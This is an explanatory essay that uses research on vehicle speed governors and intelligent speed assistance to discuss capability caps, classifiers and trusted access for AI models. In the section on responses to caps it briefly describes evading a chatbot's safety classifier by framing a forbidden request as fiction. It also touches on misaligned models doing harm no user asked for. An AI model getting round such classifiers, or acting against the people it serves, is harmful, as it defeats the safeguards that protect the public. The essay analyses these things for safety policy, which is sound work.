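# Capability Caps as a Safety Measure: What Speed Governors Show About Limiting AI Models

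## Governors, speed assistance and capability caps: the basic ideas

A capability cap is a deliberate limit on what a product can do, which a maker, an owner or a government imposes so that the product does less harm. To "throttle" a product is to apply such a cap. The oldest everyday examples are in road vehicles. For about a century, manufacturers and fleet operators have fitted cars, trucks and buses with devices that stop them from going as fast as their engines would allow. AI companies now limit their models in a comparable way. For instance, a model that could help someone write malicious software may come with controls that block such help for ordinary customers. People have lived with caps on vehicles for much longer than with caps on AI, so it is natural to ask how much of that experience applies to AI.

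### Speed caps on the road

The simplest speed cap is the governor, or speed limiter, which holds a vehicle below one fixed top speed whatever the local limit. A dedicated European Union law requires them on lorries and buses. A governor set at 56 mph restricts a lorry's speed most of the time on a motorway, but it has no effect in a village with a 30 mph limit, where the driver can still go 50.

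Intelligent speed assistance (ISA, called "intelligent speed adaptation" in older papers) closes that gap. An ISA system identifies the speed limit on the road the vehicle is using, then warns the driver or keeps the vehicle within it. The limit can come from a digital map and satellite positioning, from a camera that recognises road signs, or from both, according to Road Safety GB's *UK drivers encouraged to use ISA in vehicles* (2025).

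Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008), in *ISA-UK intelligent speed adaptation*, describe one such system, which they fitted to a fleet of Skoda family cars for trials in Britain. A satellite receiver, helped by motion sensors where trees or tunnels blocked the signal, located the car on a map that held the speed limit for each stretch of road. Until the car reached 90% of the limit, the signal from the accelerator pedal went straight to the engine. From then on, a computer calculated how much throttle would hold the car at the limit and sent the engine either that amount or the throttle the driver had requested, whichever was smaller. If the car still went more than 2% over the limit, the system applied the brake. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2017) describes a gentler version of ISA that only cuts engine power, as if the driver had lifted a foot off the accelerator, and leaves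 the braking to the driver.

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) has three levels. A driver stuck behind a van doing 25 mph in a 30 mph zone might want to pass it quickly, and would reach 38 mph while passing.

Advisory ISA only warns the driver. When the car exceeds 30, a symbol flashes or a tone sounds, but the engine still responds to the accelerator. The driver can reach 38 and pass the van despite the warning.

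Voluntary ISA limits the speed but lets the driver override it. At 30 the car stops gaining speed. To speed up to 38, the driver pushes the accelerator to the floor or, in the British trial cars, presses a red button on the steering wheel. The limiter automatically turns back on when the car drops below 30.

Mandatory ISA has no override, so the car stays at 30 mph even if the driver presses the pedal to the floor. If the driver needs to gain 30 metres on the van to pass it, that takes about 13 seconds at 30 mph, compared with about 5 at 38 mph, and the driver may be on the wrong side of the road the whole time. Carsten and colleagues were worried enough about this manoeuvre to study it separately in a driving simulator.

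Terms for the types of intelligent speed assistance (ISA) vary between sources. The road-safety charity Brake, in *Intelligent speed assistance*, uses "intervening" for ISA that slows the car but lets the driver override it. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, adds a "half-open" type, in which the accelerator stiffens, making speeding harder but still possible. Some sources use "voluntary" to mean that the driver can switch the system on or off, while others, including *Seminar on ISA systems*, use it to mean that the driver can easily override the limit while the system is running.

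"Mandatory" is a more confusing term. European law has required ISA on all new vehicles sold since July 2024, as Reagan and Cicchino (2025) note in *ISA in the USA?*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) also requires that drivers be able to switch the system off and to exceed the speed it prompts. The law obliges manufacturers to fit ISA but does not oblige drivers to follow its advice, so this is not mandatory ISA in the sense above. The regulation accurately defines ISA as a system "to aid the driver".

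One reason to let drivers override ISA is that it makes mistakes. Its map may be out of date, or its camera may read a sign on a slip road. When a cap treats a harmless act as harmful, that is a false positive. If voluntary ISA wrongly applies a 30 mph limit on a motorway, the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator. Mandatory ISA would hold the car at 30 mph among traffic doing 70.

### What it means to cap an AI model

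An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the weights, using vast amounts of text, images or code, until the model gives useful answers. A model is "deployed" once people outside the team that trained it can use it. Usually the company keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests through a chat app or other software. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them.

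A company that hosts its own model can inspect every request and change the controls overnight, but the developer of an open-weight model hands the cap over to users along with the model, much as a truck maker hands over the governor with the truck.

A car's top speed is a single number, but a model's capability is a collection of abilities, such as chemistry, programming and persuasion, so a cap can limit some of them and leave the rest alone. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, starts from the idea of keeping a system capable where people want it to be, and incapable along the dimensions that would together give it dangerous power. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, distinguishes three things a developer can limit: a system's intelligence (how well it picks out promising ideas), its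 knowledge, and its control (the actions it has the tools and permissions to carry out). For example, leaving dangerous material out of the training data caps knowledge, and refusing to connect the model to a bank's payment system caps control.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs and outputs with a safety classifier, a separate AI system that flags requests and answers that appear dangerous. The company can then refuse the flagged request or use a fallback, which means passing it to a weaker model. The company may lift the cap for vetted users, an arrangement known as trusted access. False positives occur here too, as when a classifier flags a nurse's question about overdoses.

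Developers cap models to guard against misuse or misalignment, which is a mismatch between a system's goals and those of the people it is meant to serve. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, trace the possible catastrophe from a very capable AI to one or the other. A cap against misuse stops a person from using the model to do harm, for example by getting its help with a nerve agent, while a cap against misalignment stops the model itself from doing harm, including harm that no user asked for.

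Guarding against misuse and guarding against misalignment call for different designs, even though the same control can serve both. Trusted access makes sense against misuse, since a vetted chemist is less likely to use a model to poison someone. It does little against misalignment, where the danger comes from the model itself. The road comparison also fits misuse much better, because speed caps restrain a driver who wants to go faster, and the car has no goals of its own.

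The *International AI Safety Report (2025)* says that experts do not know which combination of abilities would be enough for people to lose control of a misaligned system, and that the answer depends on the tools the system can reach and the oversight around it. With better oversight, the system would need more capability. A cap on tools or permissions can therefore provide some of the protection that a cap on ability would.

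### Stunting and artificial stupidity

The idea of making an AI safe by making it less able is older than today's chatbots. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it "stunting". He divided the ways of keeping a machine far more intelligent than humans safe into those that limit what it can do and those that shape its goals. Stunting is in the first group, along with confinement, incentives and "tripwires" that shut a project down when tests detect something dangerous. As quoted in *Superintelligence Safety (2019)*, stunting places constraints on a system's "cognitive capabilities" or on "its ability to affect key internal processes". John Danaher's summary of Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives slow hardware, reduced memory and restricted data as examples.

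Bostrom was not very hopeful about stunting AI systems, because a system stunted too little might overcome the handicap and one stunted too much would be just another piece of dumb software. Restricting a system's data would require knowing which data were safe, and Bostrom doubted that anyone could tell. A machine that had seen only facts about peptide chemistry might still infer a great deal about the world from them, or work things out by pure reasoning.

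A second worry, as Luuk recounts it, was that even if one system is radically stunted, another could still set off the "intelligence explosion", the runaway process in which an AI keeps improving itself. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter, adds that stunting one machine helps only until someone less careful builds another. The guide then qualifies this by noting that a capped AI might be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation. That seems a fair correction, since a delay is worth something if people use it to make progress.

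Four years after Bostrom's book, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed a much more specific cap in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can.) They called an AI "artificially stupid" at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match human ability. Video game programmers were already doing this, for example by making computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to use the method for safety and to base the limits on those of the human mind. Human working memory holds about seven items, so they thought the machine's should be very small too. People need around a tenth of a second to process a complex image, so the machine should also take that long. They considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because the system could then keep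 something like an offline copy of Wikipedia. They also wanted to prevent it from rewriting its own code and to give it human biases. For example, a machine prone to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things take, would presumably mismanage an attempted takeover.

They listed the scheme's weaknesses themselves. It assumed that the first AGI would imitate the human brain. Preventing self-improvement might prove very hard, and might even conflict with keeping the system open to correction. A machine under such heavy constraints might not be generally intelligent at all, which is Bostrom's dilemma again, and the design offered no route to a safe superintelligence. A newer problem is that the files of large open-weight models now run to hundreds of gigabytes, so the storage limit would rule out products that people use every day. A follow-up paper, *Artificial Stupidity*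 (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), called for standard data on human limits, which designers would need in order to copy those limits.

Luuk, a more recent critic of stunting, argues that intelligence is the wrong thing to limit. If an AI improves itself very fast, no operator can turn its intelligence down in time, but if it improves slowly, limits on knowledge and control will work just as well. Luuk supports this with a simulation in which agents search for useful discoveries. Each agent has a score β, the probability that it goes straight to the best idea available instead of choosing at random. If a share r of the ideas are good, its chance of testing a good one is β + (1 − β)r. An agent with a β of 0.9 can therefore never be more than nine times as fast as one with 0.1, however few good ideas there are. In a simulated digital setting it was 8.6 times as fast, and compulsory approval steps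 cut that to 2.8 times.

The simulation leaves out competition between developers, as Luuk acknowledges, and that competition matters a lot for caps. The disagreement is also really about where to put the limit, not whether to have one, because approval steps and missing permissions are deliberate limits on what a product can do too.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment (2025)* describes an imaginary company that rolls back the abilities of an AI named Emma whenever they grow too quickly. The paper objects on moral grounds that doing this to a human would be wrong, so the company needs some justification for doing it to Emma. This objection applies only if an AI like Emma can be wronged.

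### How people respond to a cap

Bostrom's second worry was about how other people respond once a cap is in place. Most of the practical difficulty with caps comes from these responses, and five of them matter.

An override is a permitted, temporary suspension of a limit. A driver who floors the pedal to pass a van overrides voluntary intelligent speed assistance (ISA). Similarly, an AI company might check a toxicologist's credentials and then lift its block on questions about poisons for her for the length of one project.

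Users may also switch a limit off, either for one journey or until someone turns it back on. A European driver can turn ISA off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. A software firm that builds on an AI model might turn off an optional content filter in its account and leave it off indefinitely.

Tampering means removing or defeating a cap against the rules. With AI models, it is usually called bypassing. A haulier might alter a speed sensor so that the governor receives too low a reading, and a chatbot user might present a forbidden request as a scene from a novel so that the classifier misses it. Designers plan for tampering. Carsten and colleagues, for example, hid their equipment behind the glove box and beside the spare wheel, partly to keep drivers away from it.

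Substitution means switching from a capped product to one without the cap. For example, an employee whose company van has a governor drives her own car instead, and a user who can't get an answer from a capped model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, asks an open-weight model the same question.

Defection occurs when a maker drops or refuses a cap to gain on rivals that keep theirs. A carmaker might abandon a self-imposed top speed after losing buyers to a faster competitor, and an AI developer might loosen its classifiers the week a rival releases a less restrictive model. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) expected the temptation to be strong, because advanced AI would give its creators immense power and "the logic of arms races will be hard to resist". Pressure can also come from inside a company. Danaher's summary for IEET includes Bostrom's warning that developers may lose patience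 with tripwires that keep halting their work.

A stronger lock makes a cap harder to tamper with, but it does not prevent substitution or defection. It may encourage both, since people who cannot get round a cap have more reason to avoid capped products. A cap can therefore work perfectly on the product it limits without making anyone safer. For both roads and AI, the question is whether limiting capability is still a workable way to improve safety once drivers, users and manufacturers have responded to it, or whether it mainly leads people to find ways round the cap and rewards the companies that leave it out.

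## What speed caps did in controlled trials

A British trial from 2004 to 2006 provides some of the most detailed evidence on how ordinary drivers behave with a speed cap. It tested voluntary ISA, which the driver can override. Earlier trials had left large gaps, as Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues explain in *Final Report* (2008). In 1997, 25 drivers in the Swedish town of Eslöv spent two months with limiters on their cars, but nobody recorded how they drove outside the town. Sweden then equipped about 4,500 vehicles in four towns, most with only a warning buzzer. Lund was the only town where researchers systematically logged the speeds of drivers whose accelerators pushed back. The British researchers wanted months of data from the same people on every type of road, with and without the cap.

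### The British trial

The University of Leeds and the engineering company MIRA converted 20 Skoda estate cars and lent them to four groups of 20 drivers in turn. Two groups lived around Leeds, a large city, and two in Leicestershire, where the trial area was mostly countryside and small towns. In each area, one group were private motorists and the other were fleet drivers, mostly council employees who drove for work. Each driver had a car for six months, with ISA off for the first month to record their normal driving, on for the next four, and off for the last to test whether any change persisted without the cap. The cars logged their speed ten times a second over 570,660 km. Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007) analysed the driving of the 79 people with complete data in *Overall Field Trial Results*.

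The accelerator pedal vibrated if the driver demanded over 40% more throttle than the limiter allowed. When the driver overrode the limiter, with the red button or by flooring the pedal, the car beeped and the circle around the speed limit on the dashboard display disappeared. One press overrode the limiter until the car dropped below the limit, the car entered a new speed zone, or the driver pressed a green button. A separate emergency button disabled the whole system until the driver turned off the ignition, but the researchers told drivers to use it only if something broke.

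The designers chose the automatic return because of an earlier British project. Drivers in that project had to re-engage the limiter whenever the speed limit changed, and compliance fell as they got used to the car, even though the researchers studied only two drives. Carsten and colleagues feared that a long trial of such a system would produce very little driving with the cap on, so they built one that was on unless the driver overrode it.

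### What happened to speeding

Lai and colleagues measured speeding as the share of distance that drivers covered above the speed limit. The last column below gives the share of distance that drivers covered with the limiter overridden during the four months with ISA.

| Speed limit | Speeding, month before | Speeding, months with ISA | Speeding, month after | ISA overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
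| 20 mph | 43.2% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 13.3% |
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% | 7.0% |
| 60 mph | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% | 16.3% |

Speeding fell on every type of road while ISA was on, and the reductions were statistically significant except on 20 and 60 mph roads. The 20 mph figures come from very little driving, since only 40 of the participants ever entered such a zone. The 60 mph limit applies mostly to rural single carriageways, where bends and traffic already kept drivers below it, so there was little speeding for the cap to prevent.

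These reductions are modest for a device meant to hold the car at the limit. On 30 mph roads, drivers were still speeding for 35% of the distance, although they overrode the limiter for only about 8%. Even if they were speeding throughout that 8%, overriding would explain less than a quarter of the remaining speeding.

Much of the rest came from the device itself. Its engineers had set the throttle threshold high enough for the car to reach the limit uphill, so it could creep over the limit on the flat or downhill. The system also reacted with a lag, so a car entering a lower limit took a moment to slow down.

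Drivers' habits added to the problem. Without ISA, many kept to the limit by watching the speedometer, which read up to 33 mph when the car was doing 30, so they tended to drive slightly under it. With ISA, they relied on the feel of the pedal instead and lost that margin, so some may have ended up slightly over the limit.

The cap mainly slowed the fastest driving and left driving below the limit much as it was. The 85th percentile speed here is the speed that drivers stayed below for 85% of the distance. On 30 mph roads it fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph, while the average speed fell by only 0.7 mph. On 70 mph roads it fell from 78.0 to 73.7 mph, and the average fell by 3.1 mph. The share of distance driven above the limit hides much of this effect because it treats 31 mph in a 30 mph zone the same as 45 mph.

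The limiter may also have had wider benefits. The cars recorded 19 episodes of sudden, severe braking in 308,320 km with the limiter engaged, compared with 24 in 242,860 km without it. But the numbers are small, and the researchers had no video to confirm what had happened.

Researchers also rode with the drivers along a fixed route at four points in the trial and noted their mistakes and risky acts. In the first Leeds group, the average score fell from 22.9 before ISA to 4.5 after a month with it and 3.7 after four months, then rose to 8.7 a month after the researchers switched it off. With ISA on, drivers chose speeds better suited to the road but drove through amber lights more often. Carsten and colleagues suggest that the drivers were trying to make up lost time. There were few such incidents, but they are a warning that people may respond to a cap on one risky behaviour by doing more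 of another.

Most of the speeding came back when the cap came off. The amount of speeding in the last month did not differ significantly from the first month on any type of road. Four months with the cap had not made a habit of keeping to the limit, even though some of the drivers' attitudes had improved. Their stated intention to speed was at its lowest at the end of the trial, and they were less likely than before to believe that speeding would get them to their destination sooner, but they were more likely to think that it would make them feel good.

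### Who overrode the limiter

Across all roads, drivers overrode ISA for about 9.3% of the distance they drove while it was available. Nearly half of that 9.3% was on 70 mph roads, mostly motorways, where Lai and colleagues think drivers may have regarded speeding as acceptable. The researchers were more worried about overriding in towns, where drivers are most likely to meet pedestrians and cyclists.

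The researchers compared men with women, drivers under 40 with older ones, and private motorists with fleet drivers. They also used a questionnaire to split the sample by how strongly each person intended to speed.

| Drivers | ISA overridden on 30 mph roads | ISA overridden on 70 mph roads |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.3% | 18.3% |
| Women | 6.6% | 12.9% |
| Younger | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Older | 6.6% | 13.4% |
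| Stronger intention to speed | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| Weaker intention to speed | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Private motorists | 10.6% | 13.8% |
| Fleet drivers | 5.5% | 19.6% |

Men and younger drivers overrode the limiter more than women and older drivers on both types of road. They also drove faster and covered more of their distance above the limit, so they had the most to gain from a cap. People who intended to speed overrode it much more on motorways, though not in towns. Lai and colleagues concluded from this that there was "a general tendency for those who need it most to use it least", and they proposed incentives for keeping the limiter engaged.

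The conclusion is right about use, but drivers who override a cap more often do not necessarily benefit less from it. In the same report, statistical tests suggest that ISA reduced speeds more among men than among women, and more among younger drivers than older ones. Men and younger drivers had more speeding to cut, and even the younger group left the limiter engaged for about four-fifths of their distance on 70 mph roads. ISA also reduced speeding about as well among drivers who intended to speed as among those who did not. The drivers who overrode the cap more often would have improved further if they had left it alone.

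Dividing drivers by intention is also imprecise, because intention explained only 11% of the variation in how much they actually sped. The belief that speeding raises one's own risk of an accident predicted speeding better.

Fleet drivers overrode the speed cap about half as much as private motorists on 30 mph roads but considerably more on 70 mph roads. Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008), in *Executive Summary of Project Results*, suggest that fleet drivers were more conscious of the need to obey urban limits and had fewer qualms about overriding on fast roads. They also mistakenly state that private motorists overrode most on 30 mph roads, where the measured share was 10.6%, compared with 13.8% on 70 mph roads.

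Two features of the trial suggest that overriding could be more common in everyday use. First, the participants were volunteers, and the researchers excluded anyone with a conviction for an offence such as drink-driving or with more than two accidents in the previous three years. Safety campaigners would presumably most like to slow down some of these excluded drivers. Second, drivers overrode more often as they gained experience. Lai and colleagues grouped people by total distance driven, so that differences in how much they drove would not distort the trend, and still found a rise that did not clearly level off. Some groups had only nine drivers, but there is little reason to assume that the rate at four months was final.

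A parallel trial with a delivery truck in Leicestershire had only one participant, because the company assigned one driver to each route. He disliked ISA throughout the trial. He thought it would make traffic less safe and driving more stressful, and he did not want it in his truck even as an option. But he hardly ever overrode it. He did so once on 50 mph roads, never on 40 mph roads, and for less than 0.5% of his distance on 30 mph roads. His speeding fell at all three limits. One man proves little about truck drivers in general, but his case shows that a driver can dislike a cap and still rarely override it.

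The car drivers were more favourable. Their ratings dipped after the first month and then recovered, and satisfaction was highest after the researchers switched the system off. Carsten and colleagues report that 54% would have ISA installed if its use were voluntary, and that people would pay an average of £111 for it.

Support for compulsion was at least as high, although the published figures conflict. The results chapters of both the summary and the final report put approval of compulsory fitting in new vehicles at 62% and of compulsory use by all drivers at 56%, but the conclusions of both documents give 56% for compulsory fitting. The field trial report matches the results chapters, so 62% is almost certainly correct for fitting, and someone probably copied the wrong number into the conclusions. With 79 drivers, the difference is about five people.

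### A shorter override in New York

In the British cars, a single press could override the cap for the whole length of a motorway. New York City tried stricter override rules in its own fleet. An override lasted 15 seconds, and drivers could not switch the system off. But the cap itself was much looser than the British one. It took effect only at 11 mph above the speed limit, so a driver could do 35 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit. A 2024 evaluation covered 270 vehicles with ISA and 270 matched vehicles without it.

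Severe speeding, meaning speeding beyond that threshold, fell from 3.17% to 1.14% of the driving time analysed, a cut of 64%. Speeding below the threshold did not change. The system evidently reduced severe speeding without making drivers more careful in general. That fits the British result, where ISA barely changed driving below the limit and its effect disappeared once the system was off.

The 64% cut is not directly comparable with the much lower British figures because the two trials measured speeding differently. The British percentages count every kilometre driven above the limit, including those at 31 mph in a 30 zone, while the New York ones count only time spent at least 11 mph over. The British limiter was also most effective at the highest speeds. Which design prevents more harm depends on how much danger comes from mild speeding and how much from severe speeding.

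New York's evaluation has one advantage over the British trial because it used matched vehicles for comparison. The British trial had no separate group without ISA and compared each driver only with their own earlier and later driving, so the season or growing familiarity with a borrowed car could have affected the results. But speeding returned in the last month, so these factors are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

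In New York's first pilot, drivers pressed the override button roughly 600 times. If each press gave the driver a full 15 seconds, the presses would total two and a half hours of driving. A time limit this short lets a driver finish passing a van but makes cruising above the cap tedious. However, these were work vehicles, and people who drive for an employer may have reasons to behave that private motorists lack. The British fleet drivers were more restrained than private motorists in town but less restrained on 70 mph roads.

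### Removing the override altogether

Carsten and colleagues used the University of Leeds driving simulator to study how people overtake when they cannot override the cap. Twenty-six drivers each visited twice, once for mandatory ISA and once for voluntary ISA. They followed slow cars along a two-lane rural road that in places gained an extra lane for overtaking. Where that lane ended, the road narrowed through hatched markings. On those stretches, the researchers counted a manoeuvre as successful only if the driver got past without driving onto the hatching. Each drive included ten chances to overtake, five with ISA available and five without.

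Voluntary ISA made almost no difference to how often drivers tried to overtake or how often they succeeded, because they overrode it when they wanted to pass. With mandatory ISA, attempts fell by almost half and successful overtakes fell by 59%. Carsten and colleagues consider the fall in attempts good for safety because overtaking is inherently risky.

But the remaining attempts to overtake were more dangerous. Successful overtakes fell further than attempts, so a driver who pulled out was less likely to complete the manoeuvre properly. Drivers occasionally had to give up halfway, presumably because they were running out of road, which tended to happen with mandatory ISA. When they strayed onto the hatching, they spent about a second longer there. They also showed some signs of cutting in more sharply in front of the car they had passed, especially where the overtaking lane was short.

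Drivers' habits differed a lot. With mandatory ISA, six of the 26 never touched the hatching, while two did so in almost every scenario. Most drivers seem to have understood what the cap prevented and planned around it, but a few kept overtaking as if they still had the extra speed.

With both kinds of ISA, drivers moved closer to the car in front before pulling out, probably to shorten the time they would spend alongside it. An override therefore did not remove every side effect.

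The simulator study cannot show whether mandatory ISA makes overtaking safer overall. That depends on whether the added danger of each attempt outweighed the benefit of drivers making about half as many. The study does show that an override serves a safety purpose as well as making a cap more acceptable to drivers.

### Forecasts of crashes avoided

The British team also estimated what ISA would do for the whole country between 2010 and 2070. They combined the speed changes from the car trials with earlier research on how the risk and severity of crashes vary with speed. They compared two possible futures with a third in which nobody had ISA.

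In the "market driven" future, owners buy ISA if they want it, and most choose the advisory kind at first. The "authority driven" future begins the same way, but the government or the European Union later requires voluntary ISA in new vehicles and has existing ones retrofitted. In 2045 ISA becomes mandatory for everyone, and drivers can no longer override it.

| Forecast for 2010–2070 | Market driven | Authority driven |
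|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes avoided | 10% (about 15,400) | 26% (about 43,300) |
| Serious-injury crashes avoided | 6% (96,000) | 21% (330,000) |
| Slight-injury crashes avoided | 3% (336,000) | 12% (1.3 million) |
| Benefit for each £1 of cost | £1.90 | £3.20 |

The summary gives two figures for serious-injury crashes in the authority-driven future, 23% in one chapter and 21% in another. The lower figure fits better with the number of crashes the authors expected to prevent. If 96,000 crashes are about 6% of the total, then 330,000 are about 21%.

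These totals cover 60 years, and the predicted reductions are larger in later years, when more vehicles have ISA. Carsten and colleagues predict that Britain would have 16% fewer fatal crashes by 2070 than it would without ISA if adoption were left to the market, and 42% fewer from 2045 onwards if authorities drove adoption. The gap between the two scenarios is widest on 30 mph roads, where they predict that ISA would prevent 5% of fatal and serious crashes in the market-driven scenario and 32% in the authority-driven one.

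Only part of the difference comes from removing the override. The authority-driven scenario also puts ISA into vehicles whose owners would never have bought it, and in 2045 it both fits ISA to the remaining older vehicles and ends overriding. The published totals do not separate the effect of wider fitting from the effect of ending overriding. Having voluntary ISA in every car would produce some of the gain, since even the drivers who overrode it most in the trial reduced their speeding.

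The 42% figure also assumes that every vehicle in Britain will obey every speed limit from 2045, an assumption no trial had tested. It makes no allowance for faulty maps or for owners who tamper with the limiter. Even the trial cars regularly crept over the limit with their limiters engaged.

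## Why ordinary drivers switch speed assistance off

The drivers in the British trial had volunteered, and researchers had carefully prepared their cars. Most people now get speed assistance because it comes with the car they buy, and they can usually turn it off with a button or a menu. In surveys from several countries, between about one in ten and nearly half of drivers said they turn it off, though some of that spread probably comes from differences in what each survey counted.

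### What the surveys counted

The British consumer organisation Which? reported the highest figure, with 46% of people who had speed assist switching it off some of the time. Lane-keeping assist, which steers a drifting car back into its lane, came next at 42%, and the figure for automatic emergency braking was 34%. Deltapoll surveyed 1,561 UK car owners for Which? between 10 and 13 January 2025 and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Which? uses "speed assist" for both systems that warn drivers and systems that limit speed, so the 46% mixes advisory and voluntary ISA.

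In Brake's *Choosing a new vehicle*, a much lower share of drivers, 10.9%, named ISA when asked "Have you switched off any of these safety features?" Which? counted only people who had the feature. If Brake counted everyone who answered, including people whose cars had no ISA, that would lower its figure.

The German Road Safety Council, or DVR (2026), commissioned a survey of 507 truck drivers. According to trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems*, 19% frequently switched assistance systems off and another 40% did so occasionally. Fewer drivers switched off speed assistance (16%) than lane keeping (56%), according to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026).

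In Australia, the insurer AAMI (2025) had a polling company ask 2,007 drivers a very broad question, and 18% said yes.

| Sample | What the survey asked or counted | Any assistance feature | Speed assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,561 car owners, UK, January 2025 | Switching off at least some of the time | 54% | 46% of users |
| 507 truck drivers, Germany, published March 2026 | Switching off frequently or occasionally | 59% | 16% |
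| 2,007 car drivers, Australia, June 2025 | "Have you ever dialled down or turned off any safety features in your car?" | 18% | Not reported |

Only AAMI published its exact question; the descriptions in the other two rows paraphrase the reported results.

*Why 60% of Aussies hate this crucial car feature* (caradvice99, 2026) reports that the research centre of IAG, a second Australian insurer, said 60% of drivers were turning off driver-assistance features, a much higher figure than AAMI's. AAMI's figure should have been higher, since its "ever" includes people who turned something down once, years ago. The gap may come from the samples, because AAMI surveyed drivers in general, and many of them presumably have older cars with nothing to switch off.

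Percentages from these surveys also change meaning when people repeat them. Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025) write in *Driver assist technology saves lives* that nearly 45% of drivers have turned off lane-keeping assist. That matches AAMI's figure, but AAMI asked only the 18% of drivers who had already admitted turning something off, so the figure represents about 8% of all the drivers it surveyed.

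### Why "ever turned it off" is not a share of driving

In the British trial, drivers overrode the limiter for 9.3% of the distance they drove. The 46% from Which? is a share of people, not of distance, so the two figures do not show that ordinary drivers reject speed assistance five times as often as the trial's volunteers.

The Which? question doesn't measure how much driving is done with the system off. Suppose 46 out of 100 drivers switch it off, each on one journey in twenty. If all the journeys are the same length, the system is off for 2.3% of the driving. If the same 46 drivers switch it off on every journey, it is off for 46%, but their answers to Which? would be the same. The question also doesn't count drivers who leave the system on all year and floor the accelerator whenever it intervenes.

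In a small British study, *The adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance by private motorists*, Day, Norman and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people whose cars had ISA that limits speed. Six drove with it on all the time, 11 used it for particular journeys and three never used it. The share of non-users would therefore be 70% if it included everyone who ever drove without ISA, but 15% if it included only those who never used it. The researchers had to screen 750 drivers to find their participants, so these proportions are weak evidence about drivers in general.

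Logs from ordinary cars would settle the matter, but the European Union's technical rules forbid ISA systems to continuously record, keep or transmit data about specific speeding incidents beyond what the systems need to work. Researchers therefore cannot simply collect from new cars the kind of speed record that the British trial depended on.

### What inspectors found in real cars

To avoid relying on drivers' own reports, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, checked the cars themselves. From August to October 2023, trained observers at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, recorded the settings of vehicles that customers brought in for servicing. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, analysed the results for six makes. They included only systems that keep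 their last setting when the car restarts, so a system found switched off reflected either a lasting choice or an unchanged factory setting.

Of 1,214 vehicles with a speed warning, 70% had it on, 14% displayed the speed limit without warning the driver, and 16% had the whole system off. Far more drivers had left the warning on than the surveys would suggest, but most of these warnings were silent. A small picture of a speed-limit sign flashes or turns red, and a driver can easily ignore it. Of the 763 vehicles that could also sound an alert, only 14% had the sound on.

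The factory setting accounts for some of this. According to the manual for one Mazda model, the car arrives with the limit displayed and the warning off. Observers found the visual warning on in only 22% of Mazdas and the audible one in 2%. The visual warning is on by default in three of the five Honda models and model years with a speed warning, and Hondas had a much higher rate of use. Many owners had probably never opened the menu, so the 70% partly reflects inertia. The figure also depends on the mix of cars, because Mazdas and Volvos each made up about a third of the wider sample.

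Even so, the inspections are better evidence of use than what drivers say about themselves. In Reagan and Cicchino's earlier survey of American drivers, more than 60% said they would keep an audible speed warning on if their car had one, over four times the share that the inspectors found.

### Wrong speed limits

An ISA system with the wrong limit will warn a driver who isn't speeding or fail to warn one who is. Thatcham Research, which assesses vehicle risk for British insurers, measured how often this happens. Its engineers drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles on many types of road over more than three weeks, and published the results in June 2026.

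Thatcham scored each car in two ways. The first was by distance, as in European approval tests, which require the system to show the correct limit for at least 90% of a drive of about 250 miles. The second was by whether the car showed the new limit each time the speed limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the scores for all three cars.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by change of limit |
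|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The scores by distance are higher because the limit stays the same for most of the distance driven. A 20-mile drive might have a 60 mph limit except for half a mile through a village, where the limit is 30. A car that misses the village sign shows the wrong limit for 2.5% of the distance, so it scores 97.5% by distance. But the limit changed twice, on entering and leaving the village, and the car got one of those changes wrong, so it scores 50% by event. It also showed the wrong limit in the only part of the drive where pedestrians were likely.

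The MG was wrong after about a quarter of the changes in speed limit and for under 9% of the distance, not for a quarter of the time as the Auto Express headline implies. Thatcham's measure is closer to what a driver notices, since people tend to look at the display when the limit changes.

The size of an error matters too. When the Tesla was wrong, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW was wrong less often but by more. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in UK law, such as 5 mph and 100 mph. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) notes that such a reading can cause harsh braking or acceleration if the car's adaptive cruise control follows it. Thatcham's engineers recommend a simple filter to remove these values.

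Three cars cannot represent the whole market. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Thatcham says the systems in these three cars represent about 10% of those in new cars.

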